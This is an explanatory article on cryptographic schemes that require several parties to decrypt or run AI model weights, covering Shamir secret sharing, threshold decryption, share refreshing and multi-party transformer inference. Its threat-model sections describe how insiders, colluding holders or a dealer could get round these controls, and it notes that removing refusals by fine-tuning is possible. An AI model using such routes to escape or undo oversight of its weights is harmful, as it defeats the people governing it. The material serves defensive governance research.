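# Model weights that need several parties to decrypt or run

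## What it means to share control of a finished model

Under joint control of model weights, several parties have to cooperate before anyone can decrypt or run a trained AI model. A finished model is a computer file, and today anyone with a readable copy and enough hardware can use it without asking anybody. Cryptographers and AI governance researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this, most of them adapted from older methods for protecting secrets and private data.

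### Weights, inference and copies

A large AI model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations in which numbers pass through layers of connected units. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The finished model consists of an architecture, which specifies the operations and their order, and the weights, which hold everything the model has learned. Inference is running the finished model on an input to get an output.

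Inference requires only the weights in readable form, known as plaintext weights, and some suitable chips, not the training data or the machines used for training. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Copying the file costs almost nothing. Developing a leading system, by contrast, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the main phase of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

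Someone with a copy of the plaintext weights can also do more with the model than a customer can. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a person who has the weights can undo this by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Nobody can recall a copy, either. Hosting sites can delete a published model from their own servers, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

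### Why control over chips stops binding

Much of AI governance has focused on chips, for good reason. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) points out that whoever has a chip can stop everyone else from using it, and that a chip running one job can't run another at the same time. Data and algorithms, however, are easy to copy and share once they are out. In this respect, a trained model is much more like data than like a chip.

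Training a model and running it therefore call for different controls. Training a powerful model takes thousands of chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, which outsiders can usually find. Running a single copy of the finished model takes far less hardware and power, and Sastry and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to detect which computers are doing so. A government that controls access to large clusters can prevent a model from being trained, but that control is much less effective once the model exists. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes current compute governance as governance of training, and reports a growing view that limits on training compute are a useful first filter but that inference needs its own regime.

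Controlling chips still gives some control over how a finished model is used. Current models do better when they reason at greater length or try a problem many times, and this can take as much computing as a small training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, concludes that securing the weights becomes less important if developers scale up inference quickly in deployment. This seems right for a thief with a single server, who could run only a few slow copies while the developer runs thousands of fast ones. It is much less reassuring about the head of an AI company, or a government that has taken one over, because they already have the data centres. A lock on the weights is one of the few technical measures that could still get in their way.

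*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a similar approach for verifying treaties. Inspecting inference is difficult because the inspector has to catch every instance of it, so the paper suggests keeping the weights in a few physical locations, with security that can stop insiders and that another party can verify.

### The definition and where it came from

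The established name for the idea is shared model governance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) defines it as distributing control over a model's training or inference across several parties, so that either can go ahead only if all of them agree. For a finished model, control over inference matters most, but a scheme that ignored fine-tuning, which is a form of training, would leave a large gap. Although the definition requires unanimity, many practical schemes need only a large enough subset of the holders, the parties that each have one share of the key or of the weights. If any three of five holders can act, for example, one lost share or one stubborn holder can't block everyone.

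The most similar proposal concerns training runs. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large training run only after every party had signed it cryptographically, much as some nuclear weapons need several authorised people to unlock them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that no prototype exists. Shared control of a finished model applies the same requirement after training.

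The idea of sharing the model itself goes back at least to *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018). The DeepMind group asked whether two or more parties could train a model together so that every pass through it, in training or inference, required each party's consent. Two cryptographic methods allow this. In multi-party computation, the parties split each number into shares that reveal nothing individually, then calculate with the shares. Homomorphic encryption lets them calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and several parties can share the key. The group judged both too slow for training large networks and suggested a cruder method, which splits the network between the parties. Alice keeps the first layer and Bob keeps the rest. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the intermediate result to Bob, who finishes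 the calculation. Neither can run the whole model alone unless one of them can retrain the missing part with little compute, a risk the group measured on image classifiers and game-playing agents.

Two years later, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) called the idea "shareable execution control" and gave a political motive for it. Their simplest example is a program that will not start until several users have entered their passwords. They imagine two institutes, each worried about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology. Each gives the other some control over its own use of the technology in exchange for the same, which gives them a reason to accept a lock that neither would accept alone.

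Critch and Krueger also warn that if the holders disagree often and keep withdrawing their parts, the system becomes useless and nobody will want to share it. And where society has come to depend on a system, a party that can shut it down could threaten to do so. The rule for stopping a model may therefore have to differ from the rule for starting it. They consider both a shutdown that needs full consensus and one that any single stakeholder can order.

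In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023) approached shared control through data privacy. They start from the "copy problem", in which whoever receives a piece of information also gains control over its use. They compare shared control to a safe-deposit box that takes more than one key. Some of the uses they describe are commercial, such as dividing profits fairly among a group that has pooled data, computing power or talent. Others concern oversight, where a firm might share control with an outside body to prove that it is following a law, or researchers might get access to an especially sensitive model only after several parties had approved.

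Reuel and colleagues listed model splitting, multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption and secure hardware as possible routes to shared control, and asked for proofs of concept for all of them. More recent work adds further motives. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) deals with strangers who train and serve a model together over a network, and who can earn money from it only as long as no participant can take the full weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for hardware to guard the weights mainly against theft and misuse, with treaty verification as a further application.

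In most of these scenarios the parties want shared control, or at least benefit from it. Restraining a developer who doesn't want it is harder, partly because the developer made the weights and had them in plaintext before anyone else was involved.

### Reading, running and choosing the purpose

Joint control might prevent a single party from reading the weights, running the model, or deciding what the model works on. Discussions of joint control often fail to distinguish these three. Most people who worry about one actor misusing AI probably care about the third.

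Someone who can read the weights can also run the model if they have the hardware, and someone who can run it alone can decide alone what to use it for. But a scheme can keep the weights completely secret and still let one person run the model alone.

People can run a model without being able to read its weights. Customers of commercial AI services do this when they send requests to a company's model over the internet. The company's own chief executive could be in the same position. Suppose the weights are readable only inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator should not be able to read, and the enclave accepts any request from the company. Nobody can read the weights, but the chief executive can still run the model on any project without another party's approval.

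Even so, that kind of secrecy is worth having. Many safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* notes, so someone who can run a model but not alter it still has to deal with its trained refusals. The same agenda concedes that hardware custody is not enough on its own.

People who share control of a model may not know what it is used for, even when none of them can run it alone. If five holders each have a share of the weights and must all take part in every calculation, none of them can read the weights or produce any output without the other four. But multi-party computation comes from privacy research, and its designers wanted the participants to learn nothing about the inputs. If the holders use it in that way, they can see that somebody is running the model, and roughly how much, but not whether a request concerns a vaccine or a plan to arrest the opposition.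 Each holder can block use of the model but can't tell which requests to block. Bluemke and colleagues suggest that an outside party with a share in governance would know how and when a model is used. Holders learn when it is used by taking part in the computation, but to learn how, they have to see the requests or agree on a program that checks requests for them.

A similar gap arises when a party consents too early. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes "model locking" among its technical measures for a worldwide pause on the largest training runs. Locking keeps the weights encrypted, so the developer cannot read or run the model until a third party grants the key. By granting it, the third party agrees to whatever the developer later does with the model, without knowing what that will be.

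### Who might try to get round it

A lock that stops one kind of attacker can be irrelevant to another, and four kinds matter for joint control.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that building a large model takes many teams, so many people at the developer have access to its weights. It proposes "least privilege", which gives access only to those who need it, and only for as long as they need it. This is sensible protection against a disgruntled engineer, but it does little against the head of the company, who can decide who needs access, replace the security team, or order a copy before the joint scheme begins. Claims that joint control would prevent a seizure of power therefore depend heavily on whether this person can get around it.

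An outside thief may be anyone from an amateur hacker to a state. Research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, although no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. Joint control is appealing because the thief may have to break into several organisations instead of one.

The data centre's operator has physical possession of the machines and can open them, attach probes or copy the disks. Cloud companies already sell attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds a substantial but narrowing gap between this commercial attestation and a version that would withstand attack by a state with physical access to the chips.

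The last adversary is a group of holders who collude. If enough of them pool their shares, they can do whatever the full set could do, so Martic and colleagues say the guarantees of multi-party computation hold provided that the parties do not collude. It may also be hard to tell how many separate parties there are. *Unextractable Protocol Models* warns that a participant can hide its identity and get access to different parts of a divided model over time. A government with legal power over several holders could get the same result even if none of them were willing.

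One actor can fill several of these roles. If a developer owns its data centres and has appointed two of the holders, its head is both an insider and an operator, and together with those two holders makes up most of a colluding group.

### Four routes and their exposed moments

The most useful way to compare the routes to joint control is by when the weights exist in plaintext, because anyone who copies them at that point has a model outside the scheme's control. In nearly every route, the developer has the complete plaintext weights at the end of ordinary training, before encrypting or dividing them. An exception is a model that the parties trained in separate parts from the start. The table shows what happens after the set-up.

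| Route | What the parties share | When plaintext weights exist |
|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Pieces of the key that decrypts the weights | From each decryption until someone erases them, so throughout inference |
| Computation on protected weights | Shares of the weights themselves, or of the key to encrypted weights | Not during inference; only if enough holders pool their shares to recover them |
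| Divided model | Different parts of the network | Each part at all times, with its holder; the whole only if someone assembles or reconstructs it |
| Enclave | The decision to release the key to verified hardware | Throughout inference, inside the enclave |

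## Splitting the decryption key among several holders

The simplest way to put a model under joint control is for the developer to encrypt the weights and split the key into shares held by different parties. The cipher can be a standard one such as AES-256, which uses a random 256-bit key. The encrypted file can be stored on any server, since it is useless without the key. When enough holders agree to a release, they combine their shares to recover the key, and a machine decrypts the weights.

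Splitting the key takes much less storage than splitting the model file. In the standard method, each share is as large as the secret, so five shares of a one-terabyte model would fill five terabytes, while five shares of a 256-bit key take about 160 bytes. The protection is then only as strong as the cipher, because a thief with the encrypted file can try to guess the key, but guessing is hardly a practical concern with about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

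### Shamir's scheme

Cutting the key into five pieces would be a poor way to share it, because losing any piece would make the file unreadable, and a thief with four pieces would have only about 51 bits left to guess, which is within reach of a large computer. Padlocks don't work well either. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

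Shamir's scheme uses a curve instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola, so if the secret is a feature of a parabola and each holder has one point on it, any three holders can find the secret. This is a 3-of-n threshold, and any group large enough to meet the threshold is called a quorum. For a threshold of t, the curve is a polynomial of degree t − 1.

Suppose the secret is 42 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, who knows the secret, picks two random numbers, say 7 and 5, and writes

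f(x) = 42 + 7x + 5x²

All the arithmetic is modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97, so f(3) = 108 becomes 11. The dealer gives f(1) to the first holder, f(2) to the second and so on, so the five shares are 54, 76, 11, 53 and 8. The secret is f(0), which no holder receives.

The first three holders recover it by multiplying their shares by 3, −3 and 1 and adding the results:

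3·54 − 3·76 + 11 = −55, which is 42 modulo 97

These multipliers work for any parabola. They add up to 1, so the constant term stays the same, while the x terms cancel (3·1 − 3·2 + 3 = 0) and so do the x² terms (3·1 − 3·4 + 9 = 0). A different set of three holders would use different multipliers and get the same answer.

Two holders can't narrow the secret down. The first two know that the secret equals the third share minus 66, modulo 97, but the third share could be any of 97 numbers, and each one gives a different secret. If the third share were 76, for example, the secret would be 10 and the curve would be 10 + 55x + 86x², which also produces the first two shares, 54 and 76. The dealer chose the coefficients at random, so all 97 secrets remain equally likely. More computing power doesn't help, because the two shares contain no information about the secret. A real system works the same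 way, with a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ in place of 97.

The basic scheme has no defence against lying. If the third holder hands in 12 instead of 11, the sum comes to 43, and the holders can't tell from the result that it is wrong. A dishonest dealer could also give out shares that don't lie on one curve, and the holders would find out only when they needed the key. Later versions, known as verifiable secret sharing, add public values that each holder can use to check a share.

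### Using the private key without assembling it

To use a key shared in this way, somebody has to collect three shares, and that person then knows the key. Desmedt and Frankel (1990), in *Threshold cryptosystems*, objected that this person may keep the key. Their solution, now called threshold decryption, uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt with a public key but only the matching private key can decrypt. Each holder has a share of the private key and applies it to the encrypted message without showing the share to anyone.

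Desmedt and Frankel built their scheme on the ElGamal cryptosystem. The private key is a number a, and the public key is gᵃ, where g is a publicly known element of a suitable group. To encrypt a message M, the sender picks a random number k and sends two values, gᵏ and M·gᵃᵏ. Anyone who knows a can recover M by raising the first value to the power a and dividing the second value by the result.

Now let a be the 42 from the example, in a group of 97 elements, so that exponents also work modulo 97. The first holder raises gᵏ to the power 3·54, the second to the power −3·76 and the third to the power 11. Each sends the resulting partial decryption to a designated recipient, who multiplies the three together. Multiplying powers of gᵏ adds their exponents, so the product is gᵏ to the power 42, which the recipient needs to recover M. Nobody has to compute 42 itself. Finding the exponent from a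 partial decryption means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy in a group of 97 elements but infeasible for ordinary computers in the groups that real systems use.

To protect model weights, the developer encrypts them with AES, encrypts the AES key (here, M) with the holders' joint public key, and stores both ciphertexts. A company could use the same joint public key for every version of its models, with a new AES key for each, so the holders could approve the release of one version without exposing the others. For the released version, the method has no advantage over Shamir's, because the recipient ends up with its AES key.

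The holders could also run AES as a joint computation, so that even the AES key never exists in one place. But they would have to process every AES block together, and a terabyte contains 62.5 billion of them. The recipient would still have the plaintext weights at the end.

Threshold decryption also adds a risk from future quantum computers. Someone could copy the encrypted weights and the encrypted AES key today, keep both until a quantum computer is large enough to solve discrete logarithms, and then decrypt the weights without any of the holders. Plain secret sharing avoids this risk because the holders keep shares of the AES key on their own machines, which leaves no public-key ciphertext to attack. For a model that might still be dangerous in fifteen years, this is a reason to use post-quantum encryption, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve quickly,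 or to stay with Shamir's simpler scheme.

### Generating the key without a dealer

In the schemes described so far, a dealer chooses the secret and knows all of it. Desmedt and Frankel's solution is that once the shares are out, "the center [the dealer] can blow itself up". If the dealer is a person or a company, the holders have to trust that it erased the key.

Pedersen (1991), in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party*, removed the dealer by making every holder a dealer of one part of the key, a method now called distributed key generation:

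1. Each holder picks a random number and publishes a commitment to g raised to that number. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: it hides the value, and the holder can't change it later.
2. After all the commitments are in, the holders open them and multiply the values together. The product is the joint public key. The private key is the sum of the random numbers, which no one knows.
3. Each holder splits their own number with Shamir's scheme and sends one share privately to every other holder, along with public values that let the recipients check it. A recipient who finds an error publishes the faulty share, with the sender's signature on it.
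4. Each holder adds up the shares received. The total is that holder's share of the private key.

The last step works because the sum of several polynomials is another polynomial, whose value at zero is the sum of the separate secrets. Pedersen assumes an honest majority, so a 3-of-5 scheme tolerates two cheating holders.

*Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems* (Gennaro et al., 2007) showed that an attacker who controls a few participants in Pedersen's protocol can bias the key, so that it is no longer uniformly random. The paper gave a replacement that needs more communication, and proved that Pedersen's version is still good enough for some uses, including one kind of threshold signature. The flaw seems minor compared with the developer's position.

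Distributed key generation doesn't stop the developer, who chose the AES key and started with the plaintext weights, from keeping a copy of either. The holders can't tell from an encrypted file whether the developer did so, or even whether the file contains the real model.

### Refreshing the shares

A key may have to last as long as the model is worth stealing, which gives a thief years to break into one holder after another. To counter this, the holders can replace their shares while keeping the same key. Changing the key would not help if the thief had already copied the encrypted file, because the old key would still open that copy. Shamir noted in 1979 that shares could be changed this way, and *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) turned the idea into a protocol that needs no dealer.

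The holders can change their shares without changing the secret by adding a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero. In the example, adding 20x + 3x² gives a new curve, 42 + 27x + 8x², and new shares of 77, 31, 1, 84 and 86. The first three still recover the secret, since 3·77 − 3·31 + 1 = 139, which is 42 modulo 97. But a thief who stole the first two shares before the change and the third after it gets 3·54 − 3·76 + 1 = −65, which is 32 modulo 97. In the actual protocol, every holder contributes such a polynomial, so nobody knows the total change. The holders then erase their old shares.

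If the holders refresh their shares weekly, a thief has to break into three of them in the same week, however long the key is in use. Herzberg and colleagues also let the honest holders rebuild a lost or corrupted share, which protects against gradual destruction as well as gradual theft. Their protocol requires the attacker to control fewer than half the holders in any period, and a holder under the attacker's control during a refresh counts as compromised in the periods before and after it. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) presents a version for a dishonest majority. These protocols are easy to get wrong. Nikov, Nikova and Preneel described attacks on existing proactive schemes and modifications that resist them.

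Refreshing the shares protects the key against thieves but not against dishonest holders. If three holders each secretly keep an old share from the same week, they can recover the key at any later time. Holders who leave can also keep old shares. Shamir remarks that a share is gone only when its owner has made it inaccessible even to themselves, so a group that replaces its members over the years could leave behind a quorum of former holders.

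### Standards

Most of these methods are decades old, yet official standards for threshold cryptography are still some way off. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which standardised AES, published its first report on threshold schemes in 2019. In January 2026 it asked cryptographers for specifications, working code and performance measurements. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes the aim as a public body of reference material that may inform later recommendations. Submissions must include a proof of security against participants who break the rules, and a discussion of how to recover from an attacker who moves from one holder to the next.

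By November 2026, NIST had received 60 preliminary write-ups in three rounds (NIST, 2026). About two thirds propose threshold signatures, and only a handful deal with threshold decryption, including several designed to resist quantum computers. The original deadline for complete submissions was 19 October 2026, but as of November NIST had not confirmed a new date. Its first report on the submissions was due around 2027. NIST also plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable public-key encryption standards by 2035, and Brandão and Peralta warn that threshold versions of them will eventually be disallowed too, unless they are combined with a post-quantum scheme. Anyone who wants to split a model's decryption key in the next year or two will have to choose a design without an official standard.

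### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold makes the key harder to steal but easier to lose. With a t-of-n threshold, a thief needs t shares, and the key becomes unusable once n − t + 1 holders are missing. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a thief needs three shares, and the key becomes unusable once three holders are missing.

Suppose each of five holders has an independent 10% chance of being compromised while the key is in use. The chance that at least three are compromised is

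10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.00856

or about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder. If each holder also has an independent 10% chance of being missing when the others need them, the same sum gives the chance that the key is unusable. Other thresholds shift the risk from one side to the other.

| Threshold | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is unusable |
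|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Adding holders lowers both figures, as long as each holder is fairly reliable. A 5-of-9 threshold brings both down to about 0.09%. The gain shrinks quickly when holders are unreliable. If each holder has a 30% chance of being compromised, a thief gets the key in a 3-of-5 scheme 16% of the time.

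When several parties jointly control a model, a share may be missing because its holder refuses to provide it. Shamir notes that a suitable threshold lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block it. With a 3-of-5 threshold, any three holders can block decryption by refusing, and whether that counts as a failure depends on their reasons. A 4-of-5 threshold, which lets any two holders block decryption, might suit a model that the world can do without for a while, but would be a bad choice for one that hospitals rely on.

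These figures all assume that the holders fail independently, which is probably the weakest assumption in the calculation. Suppose a single event, such as a flaw in software they all use, has a 2% chance of compromising all five holders, and each holder's total risk is still 10%. A thief would then get the key about 2.5% of the time, nearly three times as often as before. Adding more holders exposed to the same flaw could not bring this below 2%.

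Shared allegiance is worse. If three of the five holders answer to the same government, whoever controls that government has a quorum. If the chance of that is 10%, the scheme is no safer than a single holder with a 10% chance of giving in. If the head of the developer has appointed two of the holders and can count on both, that person needs only one of the remaining three. If each of those three has an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance of getting at least one is 27%, compared with 0.9% for a thief who needs three of the five and can count on none.

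Refreshing the shares also helps less when the holders' failures are correlated. If the 10% risk is spread evenly over five years, the holders fail independently, and each weekly refresh shuts out any intruder, the chance that three are compromised in the same week at some point in those five years falls to about one in six million. But the shared software flaw would still give a thief all five shares at once. A group setting up such a scheme would probably gain more from choosing holders with different software, funders and governments than from refreshing more often.

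### What the holders control

Splitting the key protects the weights while they are stored. Until a quorum of holders releases the key, the encrypted file is useless to a thief with fewer than t shares, and to the developer if it has erased the plaintext. Once a quorum releases the key, the machine that receives it can decrypt everything. The holders can't then stop it by withdrawing their shares, because the machine no longer needs them.

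Threshold cryptography gives much more lasting control over signing than over decrypting a model. In one of Shamir's examples, a company requires any three executives to sign a cheque. A device combines their shares of the key, signs one cheque and destroys its temporary copy of the key, so the next cheque needs three executives again. The signature can be released safely because it is valid only for that cheque. Decrypting a model, however, gives the machine the weights that the holders were protecting, and the machine can't discard them right away because it needs them to generate every word of output.

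The holders could require a new approval every day, but this works only if the machine erases the weights every night, which they can't check on ordinary hardware. They could send their key shares only to verified hardware, or they could keep the weights themselves divided while the model runs, so that the holders have to take part in every calculation.

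## Running a model whose weights stay split: multi-party computation

In multi-party computation (MPC), the holders run the model without combining their shares of the weights. Each holder does arithmetic on its own share and exchanges masked numbers with the others. A holder who withdraws can stop the model at any point, even in the middle of a sentence.

Cryptographers showed in the 1980s that a group can carry out any calculation this way. Most later work on neural networks aimed to protect customers' prompts, so the published systems often give one party all the weights. The arithmetic is largely the same when the weights are split.

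### Turning weights into shares

Weights are decimals such as 0.25, but secret sharing needs whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like the numbers modulo 97 in the earlier examples. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-party system that uses the whole numbers modulo 2⁶⁴, a set mathematicians call a ring. The system multiplies each decimal by 2¹⁸ and rounds the result, so 0.5 becomes 131,072 and 0.25 becomes 65,536. The top half of the range represents negative numbers, so −0.5 becomes 2⁶⁴ − 131,072.

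Multiplying 131,072 by 65,536 gives 2³³, which is too large by a factor of 2¹⁸, so the holders have to divide by 2¹⁸ to get 32,768, the code for 0.125. This step, called truncation, is harder on shares than it looks. CrypTen, a widely used MPC framework, lets each holder drop the last bits of its own share, which takes almost no work. Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sigma* that later research found this shortcut insecure, and they use a slower method.

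To share a weight between two holders, the developer gives one of them a random number and the other the weight minus that number. Working modulo 97, a weight of 5 might become 61 and 41, which add up to 102, or 5 modulo 97. Each share on its own is a random number.

In a 64-bit ring, each share of a weight takes 8 bytes, however few bits the original weight used. A share of a trillion weights is therefore 8 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the plaintext at one byte per weight. One of the two holders can store a 32-byte seed instead and regenerate its random share from that. The other holder's share is then the weights encrypted under that seed. This is close to the encrypted file and key of the previous section, except that the holders can use the model without bringing the file and key together.

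Adding shared numbers takes no communication. Each holder adds its own shares, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplying a shared number by a public one also takes no communication.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

Suppose the holders need to multiply the weight 5 by an activation of 3. An activation is an intermediate value that the model computes from its input, and it has to stay split too. If the activation's shares are 90 and 10, the product is (61 + 41) × (90 + 10). The first holder can compute 61 × 90 and the second 41 × 10, but neither can compute 61 × 10 or 41 × 90 without seeing one of the other's shares.

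The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers a and b and their product c, each split into shares among the holders in advance. Here a is 20, b is 31 and c is 38, because 20 × 31 = 620, which is 38 modulo 97.

| Value | First holder's share | Second holder's share | Sum modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 61 | 41 | 5 |
| Activation | 90 | 10 | 3 |
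| a | 50 | 67 | 20 |
| b | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| c | 70 | 65 | 38 |

The multiplication then takes three steps:

1. Each holder subtracts its share of a from its share of the weight and sends the result to the other. The two results, 11 and 71, add up to 82, so both holders now know that the weight minus a is 82.
2. They do the same with the activation and b. The results are 78 and 88, which add up to 69 modulo 97.
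3. Each holder takes its share of c, adds 82 times its share of b, and adds 69 times its share of a. The first holder also adds 82 × 69. They end up with 74 and 38.

These are shares of 112, which is 15 modulo 97, as it should be. The method works because the weight is 82 + a and the activation is 69 + b, so their product is 82 × 69 + 82b + 69a + ab. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) uses this formula for its encrypted models.

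The opened numbers, 82 and 69, reveal nothing. The number a was random and each possible weight matches exactly one value of it, so a weight of 5 is no more likely than any other. But the holders can't reuse a to mask a second weight, because subtracting one masked weight from the other would reveal the difference between the two weights.

Three holders can multiply shared numbers without a triple. In PUMA's "replicated" sharing, each weight is the sum of three random pieces, and each holder has two of them. The product of two such sums has nine terms, and for each term some holder has both pieces. Each holder adds up three of the terms, masks the total with a random number and sends the result to a neighbour. The three random numbers add up to zero, much like the random polynomials that refresh Shamir shares.

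### From one product to a transformer layer

Most of a language model's arithmetic is multiplying a matrix of weights by a list of activations. In Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, the list has 4,096 entries, so a square matrix of that size needs 16.8 million multiplications. With replicated sharing, each holder adds up its own part of every sum before sending anything, so it sends one number per output, or 4,096 in all, rather than one per multiplication.

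Beaver triples extend to matrices similarly. The holders mask the whole weight matrix with a random matrix A and need to open the masked version only once, because the weights don't change between requests. Each new list of activations needs a fresh random list b and shares of the product Ab.

Nearly all language models are transformers, which repeat the same kind of layer dozens of times. Each layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In attention, the model multiplies the activations by three weight matrices and uses the results to score how relevant each earlier word is to the current one. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive fractions that add up to 1, and the model uses these to form a weighted average. The feed-forward network multiplies the activations by another matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU to each number, and multiplies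 the result by one more matrix. Before or after each part, a normalisation step rescales the activations to a standard size.

The matrix products are the easy part. Softmax, GELU and normalisation need comparisons, exponentials, divisions and square roots, which take many rounds of messages, and in each round every holder has to wait for the others. The survey *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites an MPC system that spent more than 85% of its time on such functions.

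Even finding out whether a number is negative is awkward. The answer depends on the top bit of the sum of the shares, which depends on carries from all the lower bits. Each holder sees only its own share, so the holders have to work out the carries together. They also can't use the answer to choose what to compute next, since their choice would reveal the answer.

In PUMA, for example, Dong and colleagues approximate GELU with two polynomials, one from −4 to −1.95 and another from there to 3. They need no polynomial outside that range because GELU is almost exactly zero below −4 and almost exactly equal to its input above 3. The holders make three comparisons, evaluate both polynomials, and multiply each result by a secret bit that is 1 for the correct interval and 0 otherwise. The largest error is about 0.014.

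Softmax takes more work. For numerical stability, the holders first find the largest score and subtract it from the others. They find it by comparing scores in pairs and keeping the larger of each pair until one remains, which in Sigma takes 14 rounds for 128 scores. They then compute the exponential of each result. PUMA approximates eˣ as (1 + x/32)³², which takes one division by a public number and five squarings. For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. Finally, the holders compute the reciprocal of the total and multiply every exponential by it, which takes less work than dividing each one separately. Normalisation requires the reciprocal of a square root, which takes several more rounds.

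The parties can process all the activations in a layer in the same rounds of communication, so a wider model makes them send more data but doesn't require many more rounds. But they have to finish each layer before starting the next, and finish each word of output before starting the one after it.

Some systems avoid the problem by changing the model. MPCFormer, for example, replaces GELU with 0.125x² + 0.25x + 0.5, which takes a single multiplication of shared numbers. The developer then has to retrain the model to recover the lost accuracy. This could be done before splitting the weights, but the holders would be sharing a different and probably somewhat worse model.

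### Function secret sharing

Function secret sharing reduces the number of rounds by preparing the answers in advance. Suppose two holders work modulo 97, with 49 to 96 standing for negative numbers, and want to know whether a shared activation is negative. A dealer, who prepares random material for them, picks a mask of 60 and lists the answers for all 97 possible values, shifted by 60 places. The dealer splits every entry into two shares and gives each holder one list of shares.

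If the activation is 3, the holders open the masked value, 63, and each looks up entry 63 in its own list. The two entries are shares of the answer for 3. Neither holder learns the activation or the answer, and neither has to send anything after the opening.

For 64-bit numbers, such a list would have 2⁶⁴ entries. Function secret sharing replaces it with a short key from which a holder can compute its share of any entry. The dealer splits a function g into g₀ and g₁ so that g₀(x) + g₁(x) = g(x) for every x and neither part alone reveals g. The key's length grows with the number of bits in x, not the number of possible values. The formula that Gupta and colleagues use gives a key of about 950 bytes for a function that is nonzero at only one 64-bit number. Their GELU protocol needs five rounds on graphics chips and uses a table of only 256 entries, because GELU differs from a much simpler function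 only near zero.

Designing a separate protocol for each function is slow and prone to error. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) automates this with a compiler. A programmer describes a function as a set of intervals, with a simple polynomial for each one and any yes-or-no results that later steps need. The compiler turns this into at most two key evaluations on the masked value. One gives the holders shares of all the comparison results, and the other gives shares of the polynomial coefficients for the interval that contains the input. The holders then evaluate the polynomial with Beaver triples. The compiler also pads the keys to a fixed size, because a key whose length varied with the mask could leak information about the mask. FuseFSS doesn't cover the search for the largest score in softmax, which still takes a series of comparisons.

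### What the dealer can learn and block

A dealer who only hands out triples and keys learns nothing about the weights. But the dealer knows every mask and each holder sees the masked values, so the dealer and any one holder can together recover the weights. In the worked example, a dealer who knows that a is 20 needs only to hear from one holder that the opened number was 82. The sum is 102, which modulo 97 gives the weight, 5.

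A model shared between two holders and supplied by a dealer therefore has three parties, any two of which can recover the weights. Adding holders doesn't help, because even with ten, the dealer needs only the cooperation of one holder or a tap on an unencrypted line between two of them. This risk seems to deserve more attention than it gets, since Sigma and FuseFSS both assume an honest dealer.

Two holders can do without a separate dealer by producing triples themselves with slower cryptographic protocols, and replicated sharing needs no triples. Li and colleagues also describe a design in which the user acts as the dealer. This works for a user who wants to protect a prompt, but it would be a poor choice for shared weights, because the user could recover them with the help of just one holder.

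A dealer can also stop the model by refusing to supply more masks and keys, since each works only once. A single pass over 128 tokens (words or parts of words) in a model with 1.3 billion weights uses up about 66 gigabytes of FuseFSS keys. A regulator acting as dealer could therefore ration how much the holders run a model, but could not control what they run it for. Rationing would not restrain two holders who pooled their shares, because they could then run the model in plaintext.

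A dishonest dealer could also make the results wrong. If c were 39 instead of 38 in the worked example, the product would come out as 16, and the holders could not detect the error.

### How many holders can run the model, and how many can take it

The number of holders needed to run a model can be larger than the number who can rebuild its weights.

| Arrangement | Needed to run the model | Enough to rebuild the weights |
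|---|---|---|
| Two holders who make their own triples | Both | Both |
| Two holders and a dealer | Both, with the dealer's supplies | Any two of the three parties |
| Three holders, replicated sharing | All three | Any two |
| Five holders, additive sharing, no dealer | All five | All five |
| Five holders, Shamir shares of degree 2 | All five | Any three |
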